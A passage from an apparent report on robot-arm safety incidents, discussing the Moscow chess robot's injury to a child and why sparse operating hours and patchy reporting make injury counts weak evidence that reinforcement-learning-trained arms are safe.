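| Moscow chess robot, 2022 | No sign of reinforcement learning | A child's broken finger | Video and officials' statements, no technical report |

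The first three cases involved reinforcement learning and damaged only the robots. The one confirmed injury came from a machine that, as far as reported, was not trained with reinforcement learning.

That injury is relevant to learning robots because the safeguards that failed had little to do with how the arm chose its movements. To protect a trapped finger, a gripper needs the same force limit and release whether a fixed program or a neural network closed it. We cannot tell from this case whether learned policies are more likely to trap a finger. A fixed program at least closes the gripper at predictable moments, so people who work near it can learn when to keep their hands away.

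The lack of reported injuries from arms trained by reinforcement learning is weak evidence that they are safe. Few such arms exist, and most run for short periods with experts nearby. HIL-SERL reports training times that add up to about 21 hours across its tasks. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about one injury every seven hours. Nobody believes the true rate is close to that, but this confidence comes from the system's design and its operators' care rather than from the injury record.

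Reporting is also patchy. Research papers are written to present a method, and injuries or breakages seldom help to explain one. OpenAI's team mentioned breakages because they affected when it could collect its results. A laboratory that quickly replaced a few bent connectors would have less reason to report it. The press favours dramatic injuries, such as a broken finger at a children's chess match, over near misses in warehouses. Accident reports may name the machine and the injury without recording how the software was trained.

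More operating hours would help, but counting injuries is a slow way to prove safety. To show with 95% confidence that injuries occur less than once per million robot hours, users would need about three million hours without an injury, or more than 340 years of one arm running day and night. Records of peak forces, protective stops and near misses would accumulate much faster, because those events are far more common than injuries.
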